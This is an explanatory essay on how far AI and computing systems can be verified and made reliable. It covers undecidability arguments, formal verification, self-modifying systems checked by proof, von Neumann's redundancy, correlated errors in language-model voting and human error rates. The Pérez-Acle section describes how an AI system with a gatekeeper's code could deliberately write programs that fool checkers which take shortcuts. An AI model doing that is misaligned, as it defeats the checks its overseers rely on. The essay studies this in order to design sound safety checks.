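Another example concerns a whole class of machines, Turing machines with five states. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction is with "busy beavers", Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before stopping. When they wrote, people believed that about 40 five-state machines would never stop, but had not proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes a proof, verified with the proof checker Coq, that settles those cases by determining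 whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines stops when it starts on a blank tape. It follows that such a machine will never stop if it is still running after 47,176,870 steps.

The project reached this result with programs called deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) explains that each decider recognises one type of endless behaviour and returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. The general methods used in the final proof failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. The halting theorem implies that no fixed set of methods will be enough for every number of states, but it gave no reason to think that any of those 40 machines would stay unsettled.

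### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI system. They propose instead to build systems from a finite set of models and operations proven to have the desired property, combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

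An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), uses neural networks as an example. One layer of a typical network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always finishes. A finite stack of layers therefore always finishes too, so nobody has to run a halting checker on it.

Melo and colleagues note that a system can finish without giving a good answer. One could in principle run the network on every possible input and judge each output, but an input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784. They suggest a method that takes less computation: attach a judge, a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. When the judge rejects an output, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. The combined system therefore always meets the judge's standard,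 whatever the network outputs.

This makes the machine somewhat less useful, because the stock answer may not help anyone. Somebody also has to write the judge, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main practical difficulty. It is easy to write one that checks whether a probability lies between 0 and 1, but much harder to write one that checks whether an obituary is fair.

Developers can also easily lose the guarantee that a program will finish. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never produce one, so developers cap the number of steps. If they then put the capped model inside an agent that calls it repeatedly, the agent may run for ever unless its own loop also has a limit.

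Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, and it has worked for practical software. The seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, has such a proof for its C code. CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, has a proof that the translated program does what the original prescribes. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs and compared the results. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs, but the wrong-code errors they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover.

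These proofs deal with systematic faults. They assume that the hardware works correctly, so they don't protect against a flipped bit, and they can't show that the specification describes the right behavior.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification suits only highly restricted programs and inputs, so it would not help with a superintelligence that takes the state of the world as its input. The correctness proof for CompCert, a C compiler, covers an unlimited range of C programs, which suggests that variety of input is not the main obstacle. The proof was possible because somebody could define precisely what a C program means. Nobody has defined harm to people as precisely, and that seems a more serious obstacle to verifying general-purpose AI systems than undecidability.

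### Why finite machines don't make checking easy

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about their programs is decidable. Pérez-Acle shows that this helps little in practice. If each program may run for at most T steps, a checker can find out whether a program opens the safe in that time by running it for T steps. But a checker that is right about every program can't, in general, be much faster than that. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the checker's verdict. The verdict is wrong if it arrives with enough of the T steps left for the program to act on it.

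Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with a hostile program for each. The checker that simulated the program for the full T steps was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated half of the steps, were wrong about their own hostile program at every value of T he tried. Simulating all T steps soon becomes impractical if T has to cover everything a machine could do. A machine with m bits of memory has up to 2^m states, so 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

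A checker can be fast and never wrongly approve a program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's example is the eBPF verifier, which admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe. Programmers whose safe extensions are rejected have to rewrite them, which is annoying but doesn't make the computer less reliable.

### A program that refers to its own checker

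Panigrahy and Sharan use a similar self-referring program to derive their trade-off between accuracy and human-level reasoning. Let A be an AI system that reads a program and answers "well-behaved" (the program always finishes), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version of the argument, A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. Their program, Gödel_program, runs A on the text of Gödel_program. If A answers "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise, it returns 0 and stops.

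Suppose A is accurate, meaning here that it never gives a false answer but may answer "don't know". If A answered "well-behaved", the program would loop, and if it answered "not well-behaved", the program would stop, so either answer would be false. A therefore answers "don't know", and the program stops. Anyone who follows this reasoning can tell that the program is well-behaved, but A can't give that answer without making it false.

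A never makes an error, so it fails on this program only if the specification requires an answer every time. The program also has to contain or call A, which most programs that people want checked don't do. But Panigrahy and Sharan say such calls may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general.

The person's advantage depends on the assumption that A is accurate. If it isn't, A might answer "well-behaved", the program would loop, and the person who trusted A would also be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan note that trust in a system can be mistaken, for example when it is based on incomplete tests.

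Another AI system, B, can share this advantage with people, because it can reach the same conclusion by the same steps if it takes A's accuracy as a premise. In reply to a related suggestion, Panigrahy and Sharan point out that one can then write a new self-referring program for the improved system. B will therefore have a blind spot of its own, but it can still make fewer mistakes than a person when it checks ordinary programs.

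Allowing A some error doesn't remove the blind spot. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that answers "halts" at random, with a probability that only has to be within 0.25 of the program's chance of halting. They prove that any such system that always finishes will always abstain on some program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99. They describe their results as worst-case, and say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

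### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 claimed a much larger advantage for people, starting from Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel considered consistent systems of axioms and rules (ones that never lead to a contradiction) that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For each system he constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood about its own proofs, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. So the system doesn't prove G, and G is true.

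Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see that G is true although the system can't prove it. They concluded that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a Turing machine can do.

Panigrahy and Sharan report that the argument is heavily contested, and that a core objection, which goes back to Turing, is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. The objection is strong because people can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. The system can't prove its own consistency, but people have the same problem. If Alice's mathematical reasoning were equivalent to some formal system, she could be sure of that system's G only if she were sure that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. If she has good reason to believe that a different system is consistent, a machine can start from the same assumption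 and also conclude that the system's G is true.

A person can also be in A's position, as Alice is with the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence". The sentence is false if she asserts it and true if she never does. In the second case, Bob can say that it is true and Alice can't, but nobody would conclude that he is the better reasoner.

Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people surpass every machine. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about which truths people can reach, a mathematician who sees that G is true may still make more mistakes than a till when adding up restaurant bills.

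### Systems that modify themselves

A proof about a program may no longer hold if an AI system rewrites that program. Gumbau Mezquita argues that certification can't remain valid when a program rewrites itself. He considers a fixed rule that turns the current version of a program into the next, and assumes that the rule treats any two programs with the same behaviour alike. Whether a program keeps its safety status through an update then depends only on its behaviour. If some programs keep their status and others lose it, Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will have the same status.

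Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that a system can be given lasting certification only once it has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the update rule adds 1 to every answer a program gives, except that a program answering 0 to question 0 becomes one that never answers anything. Let "safe" mean that the program answers every question. This rule meets his conditions because it makes some safe programs unsafe and keeps others safe. If the first program answers 1 to everything, its later versions answer 2, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line induction proves that every version is safe. Such a proof is possible for this program even though the theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program.

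Gumbau Mezquita concedes that certifying one specific, finite system that stays fixed is decidable by exhaustive search, although the search can take too long to be practical. He also says his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

He makes a related objection to Melo and colleagues, arguing that if a system can change, a guarantee has to cover every finite configuration it might turn into. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, let alone decide them. But this theorem is also about all statements at once, and a single statement such as "every finite stack of layers finishes" can cover infinitely many networks and still have a very short proof.

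The natural reply is to let a system accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. The system starts with a safe version and a fixed checker that accepts only valid proofs. Each new version is safe because the checker accepted a proof that it is. The checker never has to predict the effect of an arbitrary change. If no valid proof arrives, the system keeps its current version.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement as a form of proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe. He points out that the system has to pause while the checker works and must forgo safe changes whose proofs are too complex. He also argues that the arrangement does not solve the logical problem, because nothing guarantees in general that the new certification is correct. This would matter if the checker had to decide, for every possible change, whether it is safe. Lean's checker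 has the far easier task of rejecting invalid proofs.

The reply works only if the checker stays outside the part of the system that can change. Otherwise the system needs a proof that its new checker is sound, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent formal system can't prove even its own consistency. The proofs also cover only the safety property as written.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one general AI system to supervise another does not help, because the supervisor must be just as general and is therefore just as hard to certify. This is true if the supervisor has to predict everything the other system might do. But Lean's checker, which is far simpler than Claude, could check a proof that Claude helped to find, because the proof was already written.

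### How often the problem arises

Pérez-Acle's paper deals with a practical version of these questions, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules for the programs: never open the safe, publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program received, and answer every request eventually.

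For the rule about the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program up to the step where the safe opens. But no method can confirm every program that complies, because it would also have to confirm every computation that runs for ever, which is impossible. For the other two rules, no method can confirm every violation either. If one report is shorter than the other, the program may have leaked the secret or may be running more slowly in one case. If an answer is missing, it may still come. Pérez-Acle proves that, for each of the three rules, no checkable set of rules can accept all the compliant programs and no others. He also shows that any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program roughly as long as the set of rules itself.

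He then measured how often a safety test fails on ordinary programs. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, for a total of 2.2 million. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. His test ran each program for a set number of steps and approved it if the safe stayed shut. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, the test wrongly approved 30.2% after 8 steps, 2.9% after 16 and 0.2% after 32. Across all lengths, it wrongly approved two programs after 64 steps and none after 128 or more.

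Unsafe programs were rare, so the probability of failure per program was even lower. At 24 instructions, the 8-step test wrongly approved roughly one program in 200, and the 32-step test about 3 in 100,000.

When Pérez-Acle tested the rule about secrets, up to 0.37% of compliant programs failed no matter how long he ran them. Each of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test ended. This error blocks harmless programs but doesn't let any secrets out.

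Pérez-Acle's counts leave out the programs that none of his methods could classify, which probably include the hardest cases. Random strings of instructions are also unlike the programs that people or AI systems write. Half of the unsafe random programs opened the safe within about six steps, but a long-running service may do something for the first time after billions. So the percentages don't carry over to real software, and he doesn't claim that they do.

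He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Almost no random program caused trouble for a moderately long test, but the programs he wrote against particular checkers defeated every checker that took a shortcut. An AI system with the gatekeeper's code and a reason to get past it could write such programs deliberately, and the failure rate on random programs would then not predict how reliable the gatekeeper is.

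## How can a machine be more reliable than its parts?

The correctness proofs for programs such as the seL4 kernel assume that the hardware never fails, but every physical part fails at some rate. Engineers compensate with redundancy, having the machine do the same work more than once so that it can outvote or repair a single failure. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out how far redundancy can compensate for unreliable parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures he published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" and asked how to build a dependable network from components that each give a wrong output with some fixed probability.

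### Voting among three units

Suppose three units do the same job, and the machine takes whatever answer at least two of them give. Each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others. In the worst case, failed units always give the same wrong answer, so the vote is wrong whenever two or all three units fail.

- Exactly two units fail. Any of the three can be the one that works, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p).
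- All three fail, with probability p³.

The sum is 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.001, it is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for one unit. At p = 0.5 the vote is as likely to fail as a single unit, and above that it is more likely to fail.

The break-even point matters for a machine that runs for a long time without repair. The earlier device has a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour. After 10 hours, a single device has a 9.5% chance of having failed, and a voting trio has a 2.5% chance of having lost its majority. At 69 hours both chances are 50%. At 100 hours they are 63% for the single device and 69% for the trio. Over a long run, redundancy helps only if somebody replaces the failed units in time.

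### Voters that fail too

The calculation above assumes a perfect vote counter. Von Neumann's counters were as unreliable as everything else in his network. His "majority organ" has three input lines and one output line, and it sends out whatever most of its inputs carry, except that with probability ε (epsilon) it malfunctions and sends the opposite. Let each input be wrong with probability η (eta), independently. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the organ works, or if the majority is right and the organ malfunctions. Adding the two cases gives

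η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where η′ is the probability of a wrong output.

Suppose ε is 1% and the signal starts out wrong 10% of the time. If each stage consists of three such organs feeding the next three, the error falls to 3.7% after one stage, 1.4% after two and 1.06% after three, and settles near 1.03%. It can't fall below 1%, because the last organ adds its own errors. The final component therefore limits the whole machine's reliability, which is a good reason to make the vote counter simpler and more reliable than the units whose votes it counts.

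With ε at 20%, the error in the same signal grows at every stage towards 50%, where the output carries no information. Repeated voting holds the error at a stable level if ε is below 1/6 and destroys the signal if ε is above it. Even below this threshold, unreliable components leave a high error rate, about 10% for organs that fail 8% of the time.

The figure of 1/6 applies only to restoring a signal, when all three inputs are supposed to be the same. A machine also has to compute with signals that are supposed to differ, and then the errors can add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore alternated computing stages with restoring stages. His first construction, which triplicates everything, required components that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled in size with each further step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 ×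 10^76 components, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

His second construction, multiplexing, replaces every line with a bundle of N lines. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. After each computing stage, the machine splits the lines, shuffles them and passes them through majority organs in groups of three. If 21% of the lines are wrong, one pass through organs that work properly leaves about 12% wrong, and a second leaves about 4%.

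This version tolerates component failure rates of up to about 1.07%. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, and a component failure rate of 0.5%. It would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. He called the method impractical for the technology of the time, but it showed that if component failure rates are below this threshold, a designer can make the machine's failure probability as small as required by adding parts.

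The shuffling is essential because when one line splits into three, the three copies are right or wrong together, so a vote among them can't correct an error. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, errors might grow, particularly in a network that feeds its output back to its input.

### Memory that corrects itself

Storing every bit three times and voting works for memory too, but an error-correcting code does a similar job with fewer bits. The code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 stores four bits of data in seven. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even:

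- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

To store the data 1011, the memory writes the first row below. Then a stray particle flips the bit in position 6.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

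Check 1 still finds an even number of 1s. Check 2 finds three and check 4 finds one, so both fail. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, and the memory flips that bit back. This works for every position because each one belongs to exactly the checks whose numbers add up to it.

The code can't correct two flips. If positions 6 and 7 both flip, only check 1 fails, so the memory flips position 1 and adds a third error. If each bit has a 0.001 chance of flipping, four unprotected bits will contain an error about 4,000 times in a million. Hamming's code reduces that to about 21 in a million using seven bits, and triplication reduces it to about 12 in a million using twelve.

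Memory needs restoring stages as much as von Neumann's networks did. Gács (1986) notes that information stored anywhere during a computation decays, so the machine must actively maintain it. If a memory corrects single flips a tenth as often, each word has ten times as long to collect a second flip. The chance of a double flip between corrections rises about a hundredfold, and the rate of lost words rises about tenfold.

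### Failures with a shared cause

All these figures assume that parts fail independently. But several redundant parts can fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

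Even a small share of such failures makes the calculated failure probability much too low. Suppose three units each fail with probability 0.001, and 1% of those failures come from a cause that hits all three at once. Shared failures then occur with probability 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. Independent failures still contribute about 3 in a million, so the total is about 13 in a million, more than four times the original figure. Going from three units to five would almost eliminate the contribution from independent failures, but the total would still be about 10 in a million.

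*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper about voting among language models, gives the same calculation as a formula: (1 − ρ) × (failure probability with independent errors) + ρ × p, where ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors and p is each unit's failure probability. To meet the paper's target of 3.4 failures in a million with three units and p = 0.001, the correlation can be at most about 0.04%. The paper's own expression for this limit mistakenly gives one minus the correct value, or 99.96%.

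### Why copies of a program don't help

Three computers running copies of the faulty payroll program will all underpay people born on 29 February. Every copy has the same systematic fault, so ρ is 1 and the formula gives p again. Voting among copies protects against a flipped bit in one computer, but not against mistakes in the program.

The obvious remedy is to vote among different programs. In N-version programming, which *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits to Chen and Avizienis, N independent teams write programs from one specification and the machine takes a majority vote. This brings the same benefit as redundant hardware only if the programs fail independently of one another.

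Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for part of an anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

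Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. That gap is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot about 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from the specification. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the program by the most experienced real-time programmer. Knight and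 Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

Voting still helps. One can calculate from the published counts that at least two members of a trio picked at random from the 27 programs would have failed together on about 37 tests in a million. If the programs had failed independently, that number would have been about 1. A single program picked at random failed on about 702 tests in a million, so voting would have made failure about 19 times rarer, compared with roughly 600 times under independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports that Les Hatton later also concluded that versions that aren't independent can bring worthwhile gains.

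Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

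A system can detect failures by comparing the outputs of two different programs, even though two programs can't form a majority. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, which compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they stayed too far apart, leaving the aircraft to land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Comparison catches every failure except those in which both programs make the same mistake, but it only helps if stopping is safe.

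### A million steps without an error

A language model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so a vote among them can remove some errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopping place. The player may move only one disc at a time and may not place a disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone go wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

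Meyerson and colleagues split the job into single moves. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The strategy was to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The calls didn't include any earlier moves, so the model couldn't lose track of the position in a long record of its own work.

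For every move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p. Switching every vote in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the switched one. The odds that the right answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

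With 99% accuracy per vote, those odds are 99^k to 1, and each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10^-4577 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 3 × 10^-47 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Going from 34% to 99% takes only about one extra vote per move, four on average instead of three. In general, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

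The actual run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model that got only about one vote in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, the same formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three (k = 3). Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with that lead, and it finished without a single error.

They also threw away suspicious answers before counting votes, meaning any that were longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or didn't follow the required format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Few answers were discarded, so the average error rate hardly changed, but repeated votes became less likely to share an error. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. When long answers were allowed and badly formatted ones were repaired instead of discarded, both votes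 were wrong far more often than that.

Step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this step, the errors come from reading the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end. The wrong votes were split between two answers, which made it easier for the right one to get ahead.

### What made the puzzle suitable

Several features of the Towers of Hanoi helped. The prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry out instructions. A few lines of text described the whole state of the puzzle. Each step had exactly one right answer under that strategy, so the system could count votes by exact match. The steps were similar, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before the full run. In two trials on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong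 twice.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code solves the puzzle, and say they used it to test their method. They also tried letting models decide how to split up a multiplication. With enough votes, the system got all of the five-digit multiplications right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This result is preliminary, and multiplication is still a task with one correct answer.

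In many jobs, a system has no reliable description of the current state of the task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of systems made up of several language models. Most faults entered early, as bad decisions or made-up claims about the state of the task. In a third of the runs, some part of the system detected a problem, but the system never corrected the faulty state. In von Neumann's terms, those systems had no working restoring stage. Voting on each later step wouldn't have helped much, because every vote would have been based on the same false description.

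### When models make the same mistakes

Voting can remove only the errors that vary from one vote to the next. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each question correctly, voting will remove nearly all of its errors, but it will remove none if the model is always right on 98% of questions and always wrong on the other 2%. More generally, *Odds Law* (2026) proves that for questions with two possible answers, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of meeting a case in which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, correlation between votes only slows the improvement. A single such case among the puzzle's million moves would probably have ruined the run, and a larger k would have made that more certain.

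Different language models, like different programmers, often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly between the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

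Some of that agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong, which would make them look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so models can easily agree more often than they would by choosing at random. But if most of the models choose the same wrong option, for whatever reason, their vote will be wrong too.

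*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions even if each model were right on only 75%.

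At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that this share is the highest accuracy possible for any method that picks one of the models' answers, since no choice can be right when all of them are wrong. For Colombian law, a perfect method of choosing would therefore have scored about 8 percentage points higher than the best model, while majority voting scored 6 points lower.

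*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an effort to make a single model's votes more varied in competition mathematics by giving different attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the goal. The paper calls this idea intuitive but wrong, and reports that the strength of the model mattered more. It also gives a rule of thumb that N votes with correlation ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 therefore count for about 2.6 independent votes, and a thousand with a correlation of 0.1 count for about ten.

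The best voting rule can also depend on how the voters' errors are correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. When wrongly accepting something is worse than wrongly rejecting it, accounting for shared errors changes how many "yes" votes the committee should require. Choosing that number well reduces the expected loss, but some error remains however large the committee is.

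More votes can't correct a mistake that all the voters make, but checking the answer against the rules sometimes can. Both wrong answers at step 10,241 moved disc 13 onto a peg with disc 2 on top, which the rules forbid. A few lines of code could have rejected them however many votes they got, much as Lean's checker would reject a false step in a proof. Nobody has a checker like that for Colombian law. The study of the 15 models recommends better individual models, or answers grounded in reliable sources, over consensus.

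## How do machines compare with people on the same task?

Von Neumann's calculations start from a failure rate for each component. Comparing a machine with a person also requires a failure rate for the person, which is harder to measure than a vacuum tube's. Many of the available figures come from nuclear power, where risk analysts want a probability for every way a plant can fail, including operator mistakes.

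### Measuring human error

A human error probability is a person's failure probability per demand, calculated as the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one.

In *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) describe the ideal way to find such a number: have the same people repeat the same task thousands of times under every possible set of conditions. Nobody can do that for reactor emergencies, because they are rare and operators who had rehearsed one a thousand times would no longer be surprised by it.

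The classic substitute is a book of estimates. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, break a job into small steps, look up a probability for each step, adjust it for conditions such as stress, and combine the results. That version was a draft for comment, and the final handbook followed in 1983. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain how to apply the method when assessing the risk of a whole plant. The final handbook's estimates for ordinary conditions include these:

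| Error | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display of up to four digits | 1 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a meter with a pointer | 3 in 1,000 |
| Misreading a graph | 1 in 100 |
| Omitting a step from a short written list with boxes to tick | 1 in 1,000 |
| Omitting a step from a long written list with boxes to tick | 3 in 1,000 |
| Omitting a step from a long written list without boxes | 1 in 100 |
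| Omitting a step when a written procedure exists but nobody uses it | 5 in 100 |
| Failing to notice that a meter has jammed, with nothing to draw attention to it | 1 in 10 |

Each estimate has a margin of error, usually a factor of 3 or 5 either way, so the figure for a meter could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 in 1,000.

The handbook's error probabilities rise with stress. For a skilled operator following a procedure step by step, the probability doubles under a heavy workload and increases fivefold under extreme stress, such as a threat to life. If the operator has to diagnose a changing situation under extreme stress, the handbook uses a fixed 25% chance of error instead of a multiplier.

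A skilled operator working through 20 steps on a long list with boxes to tick has about a 6% chance of omitting at least one step in ordinary conditions and about a 26% chance under extreme stress, assuming the steps are independent.

Many of the handbook's figures rest partly on judgement. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) sets out ways to get estimates from experts where data were missing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since compiled evidence from plant operations, simulators, other industries and published experiments, though the collection still includes expert judgement.

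An older NRC project tried to calculate error rates from the reports that plants file after incidents. These reports record errors, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times people did the job correctly, and plants seldom file reports about those. Simulators avoid this problem because instructors can watch every attempt. Azarm, Kim and colleagues worked with an NRC simulator database containing 25,784 data points on licensed operators. The operators know that a simulated emergency can't hurt them, so it may not put them under the same stress as a real one. Error rates measured on panels of dials also may not hold for computer screens, and the NRC has asked Idaho National Laboratory to look through earlier studies for data from fully digital control rooms.

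### The lowest error rates that analysts accept

Some methods set a minimum for the probability of human error, which British analysts call a human performance limiting value. SPAR-H, for which the NRC publishes step-by-step guidance, illustrates the need for one. It starts from 1 failure in 1,000 for an action and 1 in 100 for a diagnosis, then multiplies by factors such as time, stress and training. For an action, having 50 times as long as required gives a factor of 0.01 and a high level of training gives a factor of 0.5, which reduces the estimate to 5 failures in a million. SPAR-H suggests a minimum of 1 in 100,000, so the analyst would use that instead.

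A newer method, the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, has higher minimum human error rates. They are about 1 in 10,000 for noticing information or carrying out an action, and about 1 in 1,000 for understanding a situation or deciding what to do.

Calculated human error rates need a minimum because no list of factors is complete. The operator might fall ill, pick up the manual for the wrong unit, or misunderstand the situation from the start. If causes like these lead to errors in one attempt in 100,000, a calculated rate of 5 in a million is too low, however good the training. Likewise, a calculated failure rate for redundant hardware is too low if it ignores the small share of failures that have a common cause.

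These limits are conventions about what an analyst may claim. They don't come from observing people do a job ten million times, so they don't prove that people can't do better.

### Adding a second person

If Alice makes an error once in 1,000 entries and Bob misses one error in ten when he checks her work, independence would leave one uncorrected error in 10,000. The 1983 handbook does use a figure of about one in ten for someone checking routine work against written material. But it also allows for dependence between people, with a formula that amounts to

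P = d + (1 − d)N

where N is the chance that the checker misses an error when working independently, d is the strength of the dependence, and P is the resulting chance of a miss. It's as if the checker simply repeats the first person's failure in a share d of cases. The handbook sets d at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete.

If Bob misses 10% of errors when working independently, he misses 14.5% at low dependence, 23% at moderate and 55% at high. At high dependence, his check reduces Alice's uncorrected errors only from 10 to 5.5 in 10,000, and even a checker who missed nothing when working independently would miss half of her errors.

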